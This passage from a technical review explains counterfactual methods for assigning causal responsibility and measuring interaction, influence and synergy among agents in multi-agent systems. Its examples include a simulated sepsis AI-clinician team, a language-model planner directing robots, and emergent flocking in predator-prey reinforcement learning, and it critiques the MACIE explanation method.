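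The main test case is a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulated patient has four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and glucose) and a 20% chance of having diabetes. In each round, an AI agent recommends one of eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation. A clinician then accepts the recommendation or substitutes another treatment. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier.

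The clinician is also a computed policy, so these experiments involve no real doctors or patients. To give the clinician a reason to disagree, the researchers trained the AI on slightly wrong probabilities that make antibiotics look more effective and vasopressors less effective than they are in the simulator. A trust parameter controls how often the clinician accepts the AI's advice.

Suppose the patient died, and a different recommendation from the AI would probably have led to survival. The alternative treatment may have been better for the patient, or it may have prompted the clinician to step in. *Agent-Specific Effects* separates the two using three parallel worlds:

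- The changed world: the AI recommends the alternative treatment, and everyone responds naturally from then on.
- The recorded world: the AI recommends the original treatment, and events unfold as they did.
- The mixed world: the AI makes its original recommendation and repeats all its later ones from the recorded world, but the clinician takes the actions from the changed world.

The clinician-specific effect is the difference in the chance of success between the mixed world and the recorded world:

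$$\text{clinician-specific effect} = P(\text{success in the mixed world}) - P(\text{success in the recorded world})$$

With more agents, the investigator chooses which of them take their actions from the changed world, and the rest repeat their recorded actions.

Path-specific effects, an older tool, compare only two worlds. They block some arrows in a causal graph so that a change can spread only along the others. To isolate the clinician's role, one could hold the AI's later recommendations fixed and block the new treatment's direct effect on the patient. But a clinician might ignore the AI's advice and take over whenever the patient is in a critical condition. With the direct effect blocked, the patient's condition never changes, so the clinician never acts differently and the measured effect is always zero, even though the new treatment could have changed the patient's condition and therefore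 the clinician's decisions.

Unblocking that arrow causes the opposite error, because a clinician who accepts every recommendation can then get credit for the treatment's own effect. The mixed world avoids both errors by taking the clinician's actions from a world where the patient and the AI respond freely, while giving the patient none of the direct benefit of the new recommendation. But the mixed world could hardly occur in practice, since the clinician is responding to a patient whose condition may be quite different from that of the patient receiving the treatment.

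The researchers simulated failed treatments and found 9,197 alternative actions that would each have had at least an 80% chance of leading to success. With the trust parameter at 0.6, nearly 40% of the AI's actions in this group had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. The total effect alone would not have shown how much depended on the clinician. The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose and reached zero when the clinician accepted everything, while the path-specific measure was still positive.

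This is a useful check because the right answer at full trust is known in advance. However, the 40% figure applies only to actions with very large total effects, so it is weak evidence about the AI's recommendations in general.

### Splitting the whole effect

An agent-specific effect covers only the part of an action's total effect that passes through the chosen agents. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides the total effect between the agents and the environment. In the paper's main example, a clinician accepts an AI's recommendation of antibiotics and ventilation at step 10, and the treatment later fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI and given antibiotics and vasopressors instead, the treatment would have had an estimated 82% chance of success.

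| World | Treatment the patient receives at step 10 | Later choices of the AI and clinician | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Original | As recorded | 0 |
| Mixed | Original | As they would be after the override | 0.374 |
| Changed | New | As they would be after the override | 0.82 |

Moving from the recorded world to the mixed world changes only the later choices. The gain of 0.374 is the total agent-specific effect. Moving from the changed world back to the mixed world undoes only the new treatment's effect on the patient. The result, 0.374 − 0.82 = −0.446, is the reverse state-specific effect. The decomposition subtracts one from the other:

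$$\underbrace{0.82}_{\text{total effect}} = \underbrace{0.374}_{\text{agent-specific}} - \underbrace{(-0.446)}_{\text{reverse state-specific}}$$

About 46% of the effect runs through the later choices of the AI and the clinician, and about 54% through the patient's state. The two parts add up to the total effect because the chance of success in the mixed world appears in both terms and cancels out.

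The patient's part could instead be measured directly, by changing the treatment and keeping all later choices as recorded, but then the two parts would not always add up to the total. Suppose a new drug saves the patient only if the clinician later adjusts the dose, and the adjustment does nothing without the drug. The two separate effects are both zero, while the total effect is 1.

The decomposition gets the total right in this case, but it attributes all of it to the patient's state, although the adjustment was just as necessary. If the method changed the treatment before the later choices, it would attribute all of the total to those choices instead. The split between 46% and 54% therefore depends partly on the order of the changes.

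Shapley values then divide the agent-specific part among the agents. For each coalition of agents, the members act as they would after the override, while the others repeat their recorded actions. In the sepsis example, the AI's later choices get a larger share than the clinician's.

To divide the other part among the patient's states, the method uses intrinsic causal contributions. It asks how much the uncertainty about this part of the effect would shrink if one learned the noise terms step by step:

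$$\text{score of step } k = \frac{\text{variance removed by learning the noise at step } k}{\text{total variance}} \times \text{reverse state-specific effect}$$

Nearly all of the −0.446 is attributed to the patient's state at step 13, three steps after the override. This attribution shows when chance determined the outcome, but not the medical reason for it. In a simulator without randomness, there would be no variance to divide, so every state would score zero.

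In a larger test, the researchers examined 8,728 alternative actions. The AI-specific and clinician-specific effects, measured separately, did not add up to the total agent-specific effect, with a discrepancy of up to 95%. The Shapley version of these effects always added up, as its axioms guarantee. For 437 of these actions, the researchers also divided the part of the effect that ran through the patient among the states, and a few states usually accounted for most of it.

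### A language model as planner

The same researchers tested the decomposition on a team directed by a language model. Two robots deliver coloured objects in a grid world, and a pre-trained Llama 2 model acts as the planner, generating instructions for what to pick up and where to take it. The robots learned to follow these instructions through reinforcement learning. Some cells have a random penalty, which is smaller for a robot carrying an object of the matching colour.

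In the recorded episode, both robots follow instructions to deliver pink objects. The researchers then make the second robot disobey and pick up a green object. In response, the planner sends that robot to the green delivery point, while the first robot carries on as before. In one replay, the team's reward rises from 183.2 to 199.0.

The second robot gets all of the agent-specific effect, and the planner and the first robot get none. The first robot's score makes sense because it did not respond to the change. The planner did respond, and its new instruction sent the second robot to the right place, but it scores zero because its instructions affect the grid only through the robots. A zero score therefore doesn't show that a planner was irrelevant. In any system where one agent gives orders and others carry them out, an agent that gave a dangerous order could score zero and appear blameless.

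Changing the planner's own action shows its influence more clearly. When the researchers made the planner tell the second robot to pick up the green object, the total effect was the same as when the robot disobeyed. This time, the entire effect came through the second robot's later actions, and none came from the planner's instruction directly affecting the environment. An investigator may therefore need to test the instruction and its execution separately.

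### What the data can't settle

All these figures depend on a structural causal model, and data alone can't identify the right one. In the wet-road example, we know from the tests only that gentle braking works on 50% of occasions and hard braking on 80%. Suppose hard braking fails because the wheels lock, and this happens only on occasions when gentle braking would have worked. The test results would be the same, but hard braking would have been certain to prevent the collision. The counterfactual probability could be from 60% to 100%, and more tests of the same kind would not narrow the range, because nobody can brake both gently and hard on the same occasion.

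The problem remains in simulators because two programs can produce the same probabilities but use their random numbers differently. Replaying an episode with the same random numbers could therefore give a different answer in each.

Both 2024 papers assume noise monotonicity to get a single answer. This assumption requires an order for each variable's possible values, such as "stops" before "collides". Whatever the agents do, increasing the noise can only move the result up this order or leave it in place. Slipperiness fits the assumption because a more slippery road makes both kinds of braking less likely to work, but the locking wheels violate it.

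*Agent-Specific Effects* proves that a noise-monotonic model can reproduce any multi-agent Markov decision process. The assumption of noise monotonicity is therefore widely applicable, but recorded behaviour can never disprove it, so it has to be justified from knowledge of how the system works. Such a justification is plausible for a slippery road but harder for eight medical treatments, which have no natural order.

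The researchers tested what happens when the order is wrong. They used a game whose true model they knew, in which six agents move through a small network and try to spread out evenly. Some wrong orders caused large errors in the estimated effects. Reversing the correct order did little harm, as one would expect, because an order and its reverse pair up the possible outcomes in the same way.

In the sepsis simulator, where the true causal model is unknown, both papers found similar average results with five other randomly chosen orders. This supports the overall trends more strongly than a figure about one patient, such as the 82%, because errors in individual cases can cancel out in an average.

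A more cautious approach is to calculate a range. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) gives bounds that allow for both limited data and an unknown causal model. In one grid-world test, the true value of a policy was 333. The average bounds were 183 and 398 with 10,000 simulated paths as data, and 241 and 389 with a million. Even with perfect knowledge of every probability, they were 249 and 387, because more data removes the statistical uncertainty but not the causal uncertainty. The bounds also rely on two assumptions that rule out unintuitive counterfactuals, since without them the range is often too wide to be useful.

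Lally and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of action changes that would guarantee a better expected result under every causal model within the bounds. The popular Gumbel-max approach, which assumes one particular causal model, often underestimated this number. In Frozen Lake, a standard test environment, policies based on Gumbel-max had an average worst-case value of −4.8, compared with 34.6 for policies based on the bounds. These tests involved only one agent. With several agents, the bounds would also have to cover uncertainty about how the others would have responded.

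### Causes and degrees of responsibility

An effect size doesn't establish whether an action caused the outcome. The simplest criterion is the but-for test, under which an action caused the crash if the crash would not have happened without it. The test fails when there is a backup cause. If B and C both drive into A's path, and either would have hit A without the other, then neither one's action counts as a cause under the test.

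The modified Halpern-Pearl definition of actual causation handles such cases. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, set out its three conditions:

- The actions and the outcome really happened.
- Changing the actions would have prevented the outcome, possibly while holding some other facts as they actually were.
- No smaller set of these actions would meet the first two conditions.

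In the example, B's and C's actions together are the cause, because changing both would prevent the crash but changing only one would not. The second condition also handles cases where a backup cause never takes effect. If B hits a cyclist a second before C would have, one can hold fixed the fact that C did not hit the cyclist. The cyclist would then not have been hit if B had acted differently, so B's action is a cause.

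Kerkhove and colleagues prove that this definition matches another common idea of responsibility. A group's actions caused an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy that would have prevented it if everyone else had acted as the causal model prescribes. This condition matters in MARL because the model has to predict how learned policies would respond to situations that may never have come up.

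The definition also has a weakness when applied to learned policies. Triantafyllou and colleagues discuss a bodyguard who puts an antidote in someone's coffee and an assassin who adds poison only after seeing the antidote. The person survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the person dies, so the definition counts the antidote as a cause of survival. But the assassin would not have added the poison without the antidote. Their 2022 paper therefore proposes a definition that accounts for the conditions under which each agent chose its action.

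The researchers checked how often this matters in Goofspiel, a card game. When the agents made 12 decisions in total, most games had at least 13 actual causes under the Halpern-Pearl definition, and in most games at least two of the 12 actions failed the new requirement. Correcting for this and a related problem changed the agents' responsibility scores by a total of up to 50% to 112%, depending on the scoring method. Two investigators using different definitions could therefore reach quite different conclusions from the same recording.

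The scores go back to Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and blame*. An agent's degree of responsibility is

$$\text{degree of responsibility} = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

where k is the number of other changes needed before the agent's own action becomes decisive. B and C each score 1/2 for the crash that either would have caused. If the crash had required both of them, either could have prevented it alone, and each would score 1. The scores are therefore not shares and don't have to add up to 1.

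People seem to reason in a similar way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports that this measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility within groups better than a simple counterfactual test did. But under this formula, an agent can lower its score by repeating its mistakes. If preventing a crash requires changing three of B's actions instead of one, B's score could fall from 1 to 1/3. The 2022 paper's scoring methods prevent this.

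Finding the causes is also slow because the number of possible sets of actions grows exponentially. In *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) use Monte Carlo tree search to concentrate on the more promising sets, then calculate the scores from the causes it finds.

Another option is to base responsibility on what each agent was able to do. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives the example of two automated cars at a snowy junction. The first car has an 80% chance of stopping if it brakes, and the second has a 40% chance. Neither brakes, and they crash. If both had braked, the chance of a crash would still have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%, so only the other 88% can be divided between them as responsibility.

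Mu and Najib divide responsibility for the crash with Shapley values, using the best possible behaviour as the baseline. The first car gets 0.64 and the second 0.24, because the first was better able to prevent the crash. This is reasonable if the second car was less able to prevent it because of the road surface. If the reason was worn tyres, the second car gets a lower score for being badly maintained, and the model would need to include maintenance as an earlier decision.

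### From cause to fault

A causal score can't establish moral or legal fault by itself. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) describes a real collision in which a driver braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit his car from behind. The lorry's driver could not have prevented the collision by braking. If the only choice in the model is whether to brake at the light, a counterfactual test assigns responsibility to the car's driver, who obeyed the signal, and none to the lorry's driver. A court would probably also consider why the lorry was so close.

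In Chockler and Halpern's account, an agent's degree of blame also depends on what it believed the likely consequences were. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* applies this idea to the clinician who followed the AI's advice at step 10. A clinician may be expected to foresee a treatment's effect on the patient but not how an unfamiliar AI would respond later. Excluding the effect that occurs through the AI's later choices would give the clinician 73.5% of the blame for the decision.

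That figure is only an illustration. It assumes that the clinician could foresee everything else, and it depends on noise monotonicity and the order of the decomposition. Measuring the AI's blame for recommending the wrong treatment at step 10 would require a separate counterfactual in which the AI gives different advice, so the remaining 26.5% does not represent that blame. This analysis also does not measure intention, which Cano Córdoba assesses separately by how far a policy steered towards the harm.

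*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system for auditing teams of robots and language models that assesses the four parts of negligence law separately: whether an agent had a duty, whether it breached that duty, whether the breach contributed to the outcome, and how much harm resulted. If car C had a faulty indicator but the crash would have happened anyway, the audit would report a breach that made no difference. If A obeyed every rule but the crash would not have happened without A, A would be a cause but not culpable. Du and Chen intend the results to inform human and legal judgement, not replace it.

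On a benchmark of incidents modelled on public records of robot accidents, the system assigned responsibility as the researchers had intended in each case. It also blamed nobody for genuine accidents, while language models acting as judges always blamed someone. However, it can completely clear an agent only if the agents influence each other solely through recorded messages. MARL agents often influence each other by moving. For example, if car A brakes because car B has edged forward, there is no message to record.

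## Is the team's result more than the sum of its parts?

At the junction, A's and B's learned policies each save 2 seconds alone, but together they save 10. The extra 6 seconds come from the combination, so separate scores for A and B can't describe them. Researchers have proposed measuring what agents do together with interaction effects, influence and synergy, but these are three different quantities.

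### The interaction between two agents

The interaction effect of agents i and j is what they add together minus what each adds separately, given a group S of teammates that already use their learned policies:

$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) + v(S) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})$$

For A and B, the interaction is 10 + 0 − 2 − 2 = 6 seconds when C is cautious and 12 + 0 − 2 − 2 = 8 seconds when C uses its learned policy. A positive value means that the agents complement each other, and a negative value means that they interfere with each other or do the same job. For example, if each of two drones would spot an obstacle on its own, their interaction is 1 + 0 − 1 − 1 = −1.

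The Shapley interaction index averages these values over all groups of teammates:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S)$$

*An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (Roubens and Grabisch, 1999) derives the interaction index from axioms much like those behind the Shapley value. With three cars, both weights are 1/2, so the index is 7 for A and B, but only 1 for A and C and for B and C.

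The 7 is the difference between the 9 seconds A adds when B uses its learned policy and the 2 seconds it adds when B is cautious, averaged over C's two policies. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) describes the general rule that a group's interaction is the interaction of the other members when one member is present, minus their interaction when it is absent. The three-way interaction of A, B and C is therefore 8 − 6 = 2 seconds.

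Harsanyi dividends use the same idea to split the whole result. Each group's dividend is the part of its result that the smaller groups within it don't account for. At the junction, A and B each have a dividend of 2, the pair has 6, all three cars together have 2, and every other group has zero. These add up to 12. The Shapley value shares each dividend equally among the group's members, which gives A 2 + 6/2 + 2/3 = 5.67. C's 0.67 comes entirely from the three-way dividend, so C's learned policy helps only when A and B both use theirs.

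*Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026) applies dividends to recorded traffic at roundabouts. Vehicles close together on similar paths had positive dividends, while those in opposite lanes or moving apart had negative ones. Vehicles moving apart should hardly affect each other, so one would expect their dividends to be near zero, yet the paper treats this pattern as validation. The dividends were also estimated from the recordings, without an experiment that replaced a driver.

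Replacing agents is easier when they don't react to each other. In *Det-MASO* (2026), several trained agents each produce a trading signal, and the system combines the signals using weights. The researchers could drop agents, rescale the remaining weights and calculate the exact index for every pair. Removing a car from a road would also change how the remaining cars behave.

Computing the exact index requires the result for every coalition, which is impractical for the 34 westbound gantries on Interstate 24. Measuring each pair only within the full team requires just 1 + 34 + 561 = 596 results. This shows which pairs matter when the system runs normally, but not whether they would still matter if other gantries failed.

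Interaction effects also depend on the scale used to measure the outcome. Suppose the risk of a crash is 40%, either of two agents alone cuts it to 20%, and both together cut it to 10%. Each agent alone reduces the risk by 20 percentage points, but together they reduce it by 30 rather than 40, so the interaction is −10 and the agents look partly redundant. On a ratio scale, however, they act independently, because each halves the risk whether or not the other is there.

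### MACIE

Weinberg combines individual scores, interaction effects and written explanations in a method called MACIE, the Multi-Agent Causal Intelligence Explainer. It works in five steps:

1. Learn a causal model from recorded episodes. In the tests, small random forests (averages of many decision trees) predicted what would happen.
2. Replace one agent's actions with those of a random policy, and use the model to simulate how the environment and the other agents respond. The tests did this five times per agent.
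3. Subtract the average simulated result from the actual one. This gives the agent's attribution score φ, which is a leave-one-out contribution. The method can then substitute Shapley values estimated from sampled coalitions.
4. Calculate a synergy score for each pair and three measures for the whole team.
5. Turn the numbers into sentences about each agent's share, its critical moments and its interactions.

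With Y for the result and N for the full team, the pairwise synergy and the Synergy Index are

$$\sigma_{ij} = Y(N) - Y(N \setminus \{i,j\}) - \phi_i - \phi_j \qquad SI = \frac{Y(N) - \sum_i Y(\{i\})}{\max\bigl(Y(N), \sum_i Y(\{i\})\bigr)}$$

Here Y({i}) is the result when only agent i keeps its policy and the others act at random. The other two team measures are

$$CS = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{Corr}(\mathbf{a}_t, \mathbf{a}_{t-1}) \qquad II = \sum_{i \neq j} I(a_i; a_j \mid \text{common causes})$$

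The coordination score (CS) measures how strongly each joint action correlates with the previous one. Information integration (II) adds up how much the agents' actions reveal about each other once their common causes in the learned model are known.

Weinberg tested MACIE on four small tasks with two or three agents and 90 episodes in total. The agents followed hand-set greedy rules, with a chosen skill level between 0.7 and 0.8, rather than learned policies. The first four columns below come from the paper. The last is calculated from them as the team's score minus the sum of the agents' scores, which, by the efficiency axiom, is what an all-random team would score.

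| Task | Team's score | Sum of agents' scores | Synergy Index | Implied all-random score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld (2 agents reach goals) | 7.7 | 10.2 | −0.099 | −2.5 |
| CoopNav (3 agents cover landmarks) | −73.4 | −26.5 | +0.461 | −47.0 |
| PredatorPrey (2 agents chase prey) | 0.0 | −5.0 | −1.000 | 5.0 |
| Traffic (3 agents control signals) | −4.5 | −2.3 | +0.335 | −2.2 |

One check of the individual scores was encouraging in GridWorld, where the more skilled agent scored higher (5.33 compared with 4.87). But in the other three tasks, the figures imply that random agents would have done better than the greedy ones.

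The interaction measures have more basic problems. The following checks are not in Weinberg's paper, but they use its formulas and published figures.

The pairwise formula has the wrong sign when φ is a leave-one-out score. At the junction, A and B each score 10, so the formula gives 12 − 0 − 10 − 10 = −8, although their true interaction alongside C is +8. Leave-one-out scores count the benefit of cooperation twice, so subtracting them makes it look like a loss. Shapley values don't fix this, because in a team of two they always add up to the full gain, so the formula always gives zero.

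GridWorld has only two agents, so their pairwise synergy and the Synergy Index should have the same sign, but Weinberg reports a pairwise synergy of 0.15 and a negative Synergy Index. In a separate comparison, the agents' leave-one-out scores were 4.20 and 5.80, and the full gain was 10.20. The true interaction is therefore (4.20 + 5.80) − 10.20 = −0.20, a slight interference, but MACIE's formula gives +0.20.

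The Synergy Index works at the junction because an all-cautious team scores zero there. The index is (12 − 4)/12 = 0.67, so two-thirds of the time saved comes from interactions. It gives the wrong result when the baseline isn't zero. In CoopNav, each of the three single-agent results includes the penalties from random agents, so their sum counts the baseline of −47 three times, while the team's score counts it once.

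The printed formula also divides by a negative number here. The published figures make more sense if the program divided by the larger absolute value, which would put the sum of the single-agent results at about −136. Subtracting the baseline from every result then gives an interaction of about −31, or about −117 if the program followed the printed formula literally. Both are negative, but Weinberg presents the +0.461 as the strongest emergence in the study. When the formula divides by the larger absolute value, three agents that behaved exactly like the random baseline would score +0.67.

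PredatorPrey's value of −1.000 is no more informative, because the formula gives exactly −1 whenever the team scores zero and the single-agent results add up to anything above zero.

Weinberg gives no results for the coordination score or information integration. The coordination score would be a poor measure of coordination anyway. If car A always goes and cars B and C always wait, the joint action never changes and the correlation is 1, even if no car reacts to another.

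The speed comparison is weak too. MACIE took an average of 0.79 seconds per task, but the times for rival methods, about 8 to 46 seconds, are estimates based on other publications. One of the rivals, QMIX, is a training algorithm rather than an explanation method. Weinberg also credits sampling with halving the computation needed for Shapley values, but the tests sampled 12 to 15 coalitions when only four or eight existed.

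These errors matter more because MACIE turns its numbers into confident sentences. Above a chosen threshold, it prints "Positive emergence detected: collective performance exceeds the sum of individual contributions." An operator reading this about CoopNav could not tell from it that random agents might have done better. Weinberg did not test the explanations on users.

### Does one agent influence another?

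An interaction effect doesn't show whether agents respond to each other. A and B could save time together because B reacts to A, or because both learned a fixed order. Measures of influence quantify the response itself.

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defined A's influence on B as the difference between B's policy given A's actual action and B's policy averaged over everything A might have done:

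$$\text{influence} = D_{KL}\bigl[\,p(b \mid a, s)\;\big\|\;\textstyle\sum_{a'} p(b \mid a', s)\,p(a' \mid s)\bigr]$$

Here a and b are the actions of agents A and B, s is what B observes, and D_KL is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Suppose B has a 90% chance of going if A waits and a 10% chance if A goes. If A is equally likely to wait or go, B's average chance of going is 50%, and A's influence is 0.53 bits.

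Jaques and colleagues used influence as an extra reward during training. In Harvest and another apple-picking game, agents trained this way earned more reward as a group than standard agents did. In one recording, an influential agent moved only when chasing an apple, so its movement signalled apples that a nearby agent couldn't see. When agents could send messages, influence was above average in fewer than 10% of time steps. An engineer could use those time steps to choose which parts of a long recording to watch.

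Influence need not be helpful. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that one agent may influence another in a non-cooperative way: if A cuts in and B brakes hard, A's influence is high. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) instead measures the effect on the other agent's expected return:

$$\text{value influence} = Q_B(s, a, b) - Q_B(s, b)\ \text{with A averaged out}$$

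If cutting in lowers B's expected return from 9 to 4, the influence is −5. The sign shows whether the action harms or helps B, but the value's accuracy depends on how accurate the estimated Q-values are.

Influence can also be low despite strong dependence when an agent is predictable. If A waits 90% of the time, B's average probability of going is 82%, and A's usual action has an influence of only 0.04 bits, even though B would behave very differently if A went. *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions* (2022) avoids this with transfer empowerment, which measures the greatest influence A could have by varying its actions. Here that is 0.53 bits, however often A waits. Potential influence is often more important for safety, since an accident may begin when a predictable car does something unusual.

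Other versions measure influence on more than an agent's next decision. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures an action's effect on another agent's next state, which would include the effect of one robot pushing another. *Credit Assignment and Efficient Exploration based on Influence Scope* (2025) identifies which parts of the environment an action affects. If the team earns a reward when an agent presses a button, the credit goes to that agent rather than to those that were walking around.

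### Influence from recordings

An investigator with only the logs can't ask what B would have done if A had acted differently. A common substitute is transfer entropy, which measures how much A's last action helps to predict B's next one, beyond what B's own last action already reveals:

$$T_{A \to B} = I(b_{t+1};\, a_t \mid b_t)$$

To test whether a score could be due to chance, researchers repeatedly shuffle the order of A's actions, recalculate the score each time and check whether the real score is unusually high compared with the shuffled ones.

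Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, checked this test on pairs of agents from separate training runs, which could not have influenced each other. A sound test should flag about 5% of such pairs. Over the full training runs, it flagged nearly all of them:

| Treatment of the data | Social dilemma | Coordination game |
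|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.95% |
| Drop the first 8,000 of 12,000 rounds | 3.05% | 11.8% |
| Adjust for training time | 5.05% | 8.55% |
| Shuffle only within short blocks of time | 5.25% | 5.50% |

The cause is a shared trend. Agents explore at random early in training and less so later, so each agent's actions roughly indicate the stage of training, which helps to predict the other's actions. Shuffling A's actions across the whole run destroys their trend, which makes the real data stand out from the shuffled data. Shuffling within short blocks preserves the trend. In the social dilemma, block shuffling also detected 82.5% of artificial links of one particular strength, compared with 58.0% when adjusting for training time. However, when four agents learned together in that game, every remedy flagged too many unconnected pairs as linked.

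Papadopoulos and Psannis showed that any two drifting series can cause the same error, even without learning, so it can also occur with policies that stay fixed after training. For example, two distant gantries on Interstate 24 could appear to influence each other only because rush hour changes the traffic at both.

Similar behaviour is even weaker evidence that agents influence each other. In *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026), each of twelve agents, split into three groups, learned separately to imitate its group's fixed rule. Agents in the same group then made the same choice 98.4% of the time, although they had never exchanged messages, shared parameters or received rewards that depended on each other.

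### Synergy as information

Information theory gives "more than the sum of its parts" another meaning. Partial information decomposition divides what two agents' actions reveal about an outcome into four parts:

$$I(A,B;Y) = \text{redundant} + \text{unique to A} + \text{unique to B} + \text{synergistic}$$

Information from two agents is redundant if either agent alone provides it, and synergistic if it is available only from both together. Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task.

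Suppose B and C, whose paths cross, each go half the time, independently of each other. Neither agent's action alone reveals anything about whether exactly one of them went, but the two actions together determine it, which gives one bit of synergy. Compared with neither going, both going loses 4 seconds and either going alone saves 6, so the interaction effect is −4 + 0 − 6 − 6 = −16 seconds. Synergistic information therefore means that both agents' actions are needed to know the outcome, not that the agents work well together.

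Synergy can also be positive when the interaction effect is zero. Suppose two cars on separate roads each go half the time, independently, and save one second when they do. The total time saved is the sum of the two cars' savings, so the interaction effect is zero. But knowing one car's action isn't enough to determine the total, and the decomposition gives between 0.5 and 1 bit of synergy, depending on how one defines redundancy. Positive synergy is therefore a weak criterion for calling behaviour emergent.

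Researchers have to choose how to define redundancy, because the decomposition has four unknown parts and only three equations. One common definition is the smaller of the two agents' individual amounts of information. Riedl and Rosas note that some desired properties of a definition are incompatible, so no single definition suits every case. The number of parts also grows so fast with the number of agents that a full decomposition becomes intractable with six or more.

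Practical tests avoid the full decomposition. One compares how well a measure V of the whole group predicts its own future with how well the individual agents predict it:

$$\Psi = I(V_{\text{now}}; V_{\text{later}}) - \sum_{\text{agents } k} I(X_{k,\text{now}}; V_{\text{later}})$$

Here Xₖ is the behaviour of agent k. A positive value indicates synergy, but a negative one doesn't rule it out. If ten agents carry the same information, the sum counts it ten times and can hide synergy. A second test looks for synergy in how the present behaviour of each pair of agents predicts the pair's future, but it can miss effects that need three agents. A third checks whether V predicts the system's future in a way that the agents' individual states do not, but this requires detailed statistics about the whole system.

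*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied the first two tests to groups of ten language-model agents. Without communicating, the agents had to guess numbers that added up to a hidden target, and they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Small samples push estimates of synergy upwards, so Riedl compared the results with those from shuffled versions of the data.

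Even groups with no special instructions showed synergy, although their members' behaviour was poorly aligned. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success. Groups did better when they had both, with members who played different roles but worked towards the same target. These agents had not been trained together through rewards, so it is unclear whether the same holds for MARL teams.

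## How do individual policies produce collective behaviour?

Measures of synergy don't explain how collective behaviour comes about. Its origin is most puzzling when agents flock or divide up work without being rewarded for it. Li, Li and Zhao (2023), in *Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors*, trained three predators and ten prey together in a simulated open space. A predator gained a point when it touched a prey agent, and the prey agent lost one. The only other reward term was a small penalty for accelerating and turning. After 2,000 episodes, the prey were moving in flocks.

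The average distance from a prey agent to its nearest neighbour fell from 22% to 19% of the maximum possible distance. Alignment between neighbours' headings rose from 0.65 to 0.82, where 1 means identical headings and random headings give about 0.64. Prey trained without predators showed neither change, so the penalty for moving can't be the cause. When the researchers removed the predators after training, the prey still moved in the same direction as each other, so they weren't just fleeing the same immediate threat.

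*Micro-Swarm Locomotion Optimization in Dynamic Flow using Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another example besides flocking, a simulated swarm in a pulsing fluid. Its members learned to spread out near the channel wall while the flow pushed them back and to regain ground when it weakened or reversed, although the reward didn't specify this pattern.

### What the prey respond to

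In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the flocking by first identifying which inputs affect one prey agent's actions, then how those actions combine into a group pattern.

A prey agent's policy controls its turning and acceleration. The researchers applied SHAP to observations from 50 prey over 500 time steps and found that the relative position of the nearest predator had the largest effect on turning. Acceleration barely depended on any input, and the prey still formed compact groups when the researchers fixed acceleration at its maximum. The grouping must therefore come mainly from how the prey turn.

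SHAP gave different scores to the horizontal and vertical parts of the predator's position, even though all directions in the open space are equivalent. Mi and colleagues suspect that the recorded data favoured some directions. They therefore checked SHAP's ranking of the inputs by retraining the prey with some inputs masked, and tested the results on 20 random seeds. Prey retrained without their neighbours' orientations still aligned and formed groups, but those retrained without relative positions showed no coordination.

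The result about orientations is surprising, because classic flocking models have each animal match its neighbours' headings. The result about positions is harder to interpret, because the researchers don't specify whose positions they masked. If they masked the predators' positions too, the prey could no longer flee, and this alone could have ended the flocking. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that prey need to see each other.

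Retraining shows that prey can learn to flock without seeing orientations, but it produces a new policy, so the original may still have used them.

### The Agent Response Map

For the second step, Mi and colleagues introduced the Agent Response Map, which shows what a policy would do at every point in space:

1. Freeze one moment of the simulation.
2. Place a virtual prey agent at some point. The real agents can't see it, so they don't react to it.
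3. Work out what it would observe there, feed this to the trained policy and record the output, such as how sharply it would turn.
4. Repeat this across the whole space and colour each point by the output.

The map showed sharp lines where the turning output changed abruptly. These lines matched the boundaries of the predators' Voronoi regions. A predator's Voronoi region contains all the points that are at least as close to it as to any other predator:

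$$V_i = \{x : \|x - p_i\| \le \|x - p_j\| \text{ for every other predator } j\}$$

Here pᵢ is the position of predator i. With two predators in an open plane, the boundary is the line halfway between them. Prey on opposite sides of a boundary turned in different directions to escape their nearest predator. They gathered along the boundary and followed it when the predators moved.

Mi and colleagues checked this by measuring how quickly the output changes from one point to the next. The gradient was about 40 at the boundaries and below 5 elsewhere. They also measured the prey's distance from the nearest boundary. With stationary predators, this distance settled at about 0.05 in the simulator's units, compared with about 0.10 for three rule-based flocking models. After a sudden push, the prey with learned policies stayed within 0.15 and soon returned, while the prey in all three rule-based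 models strayed further.

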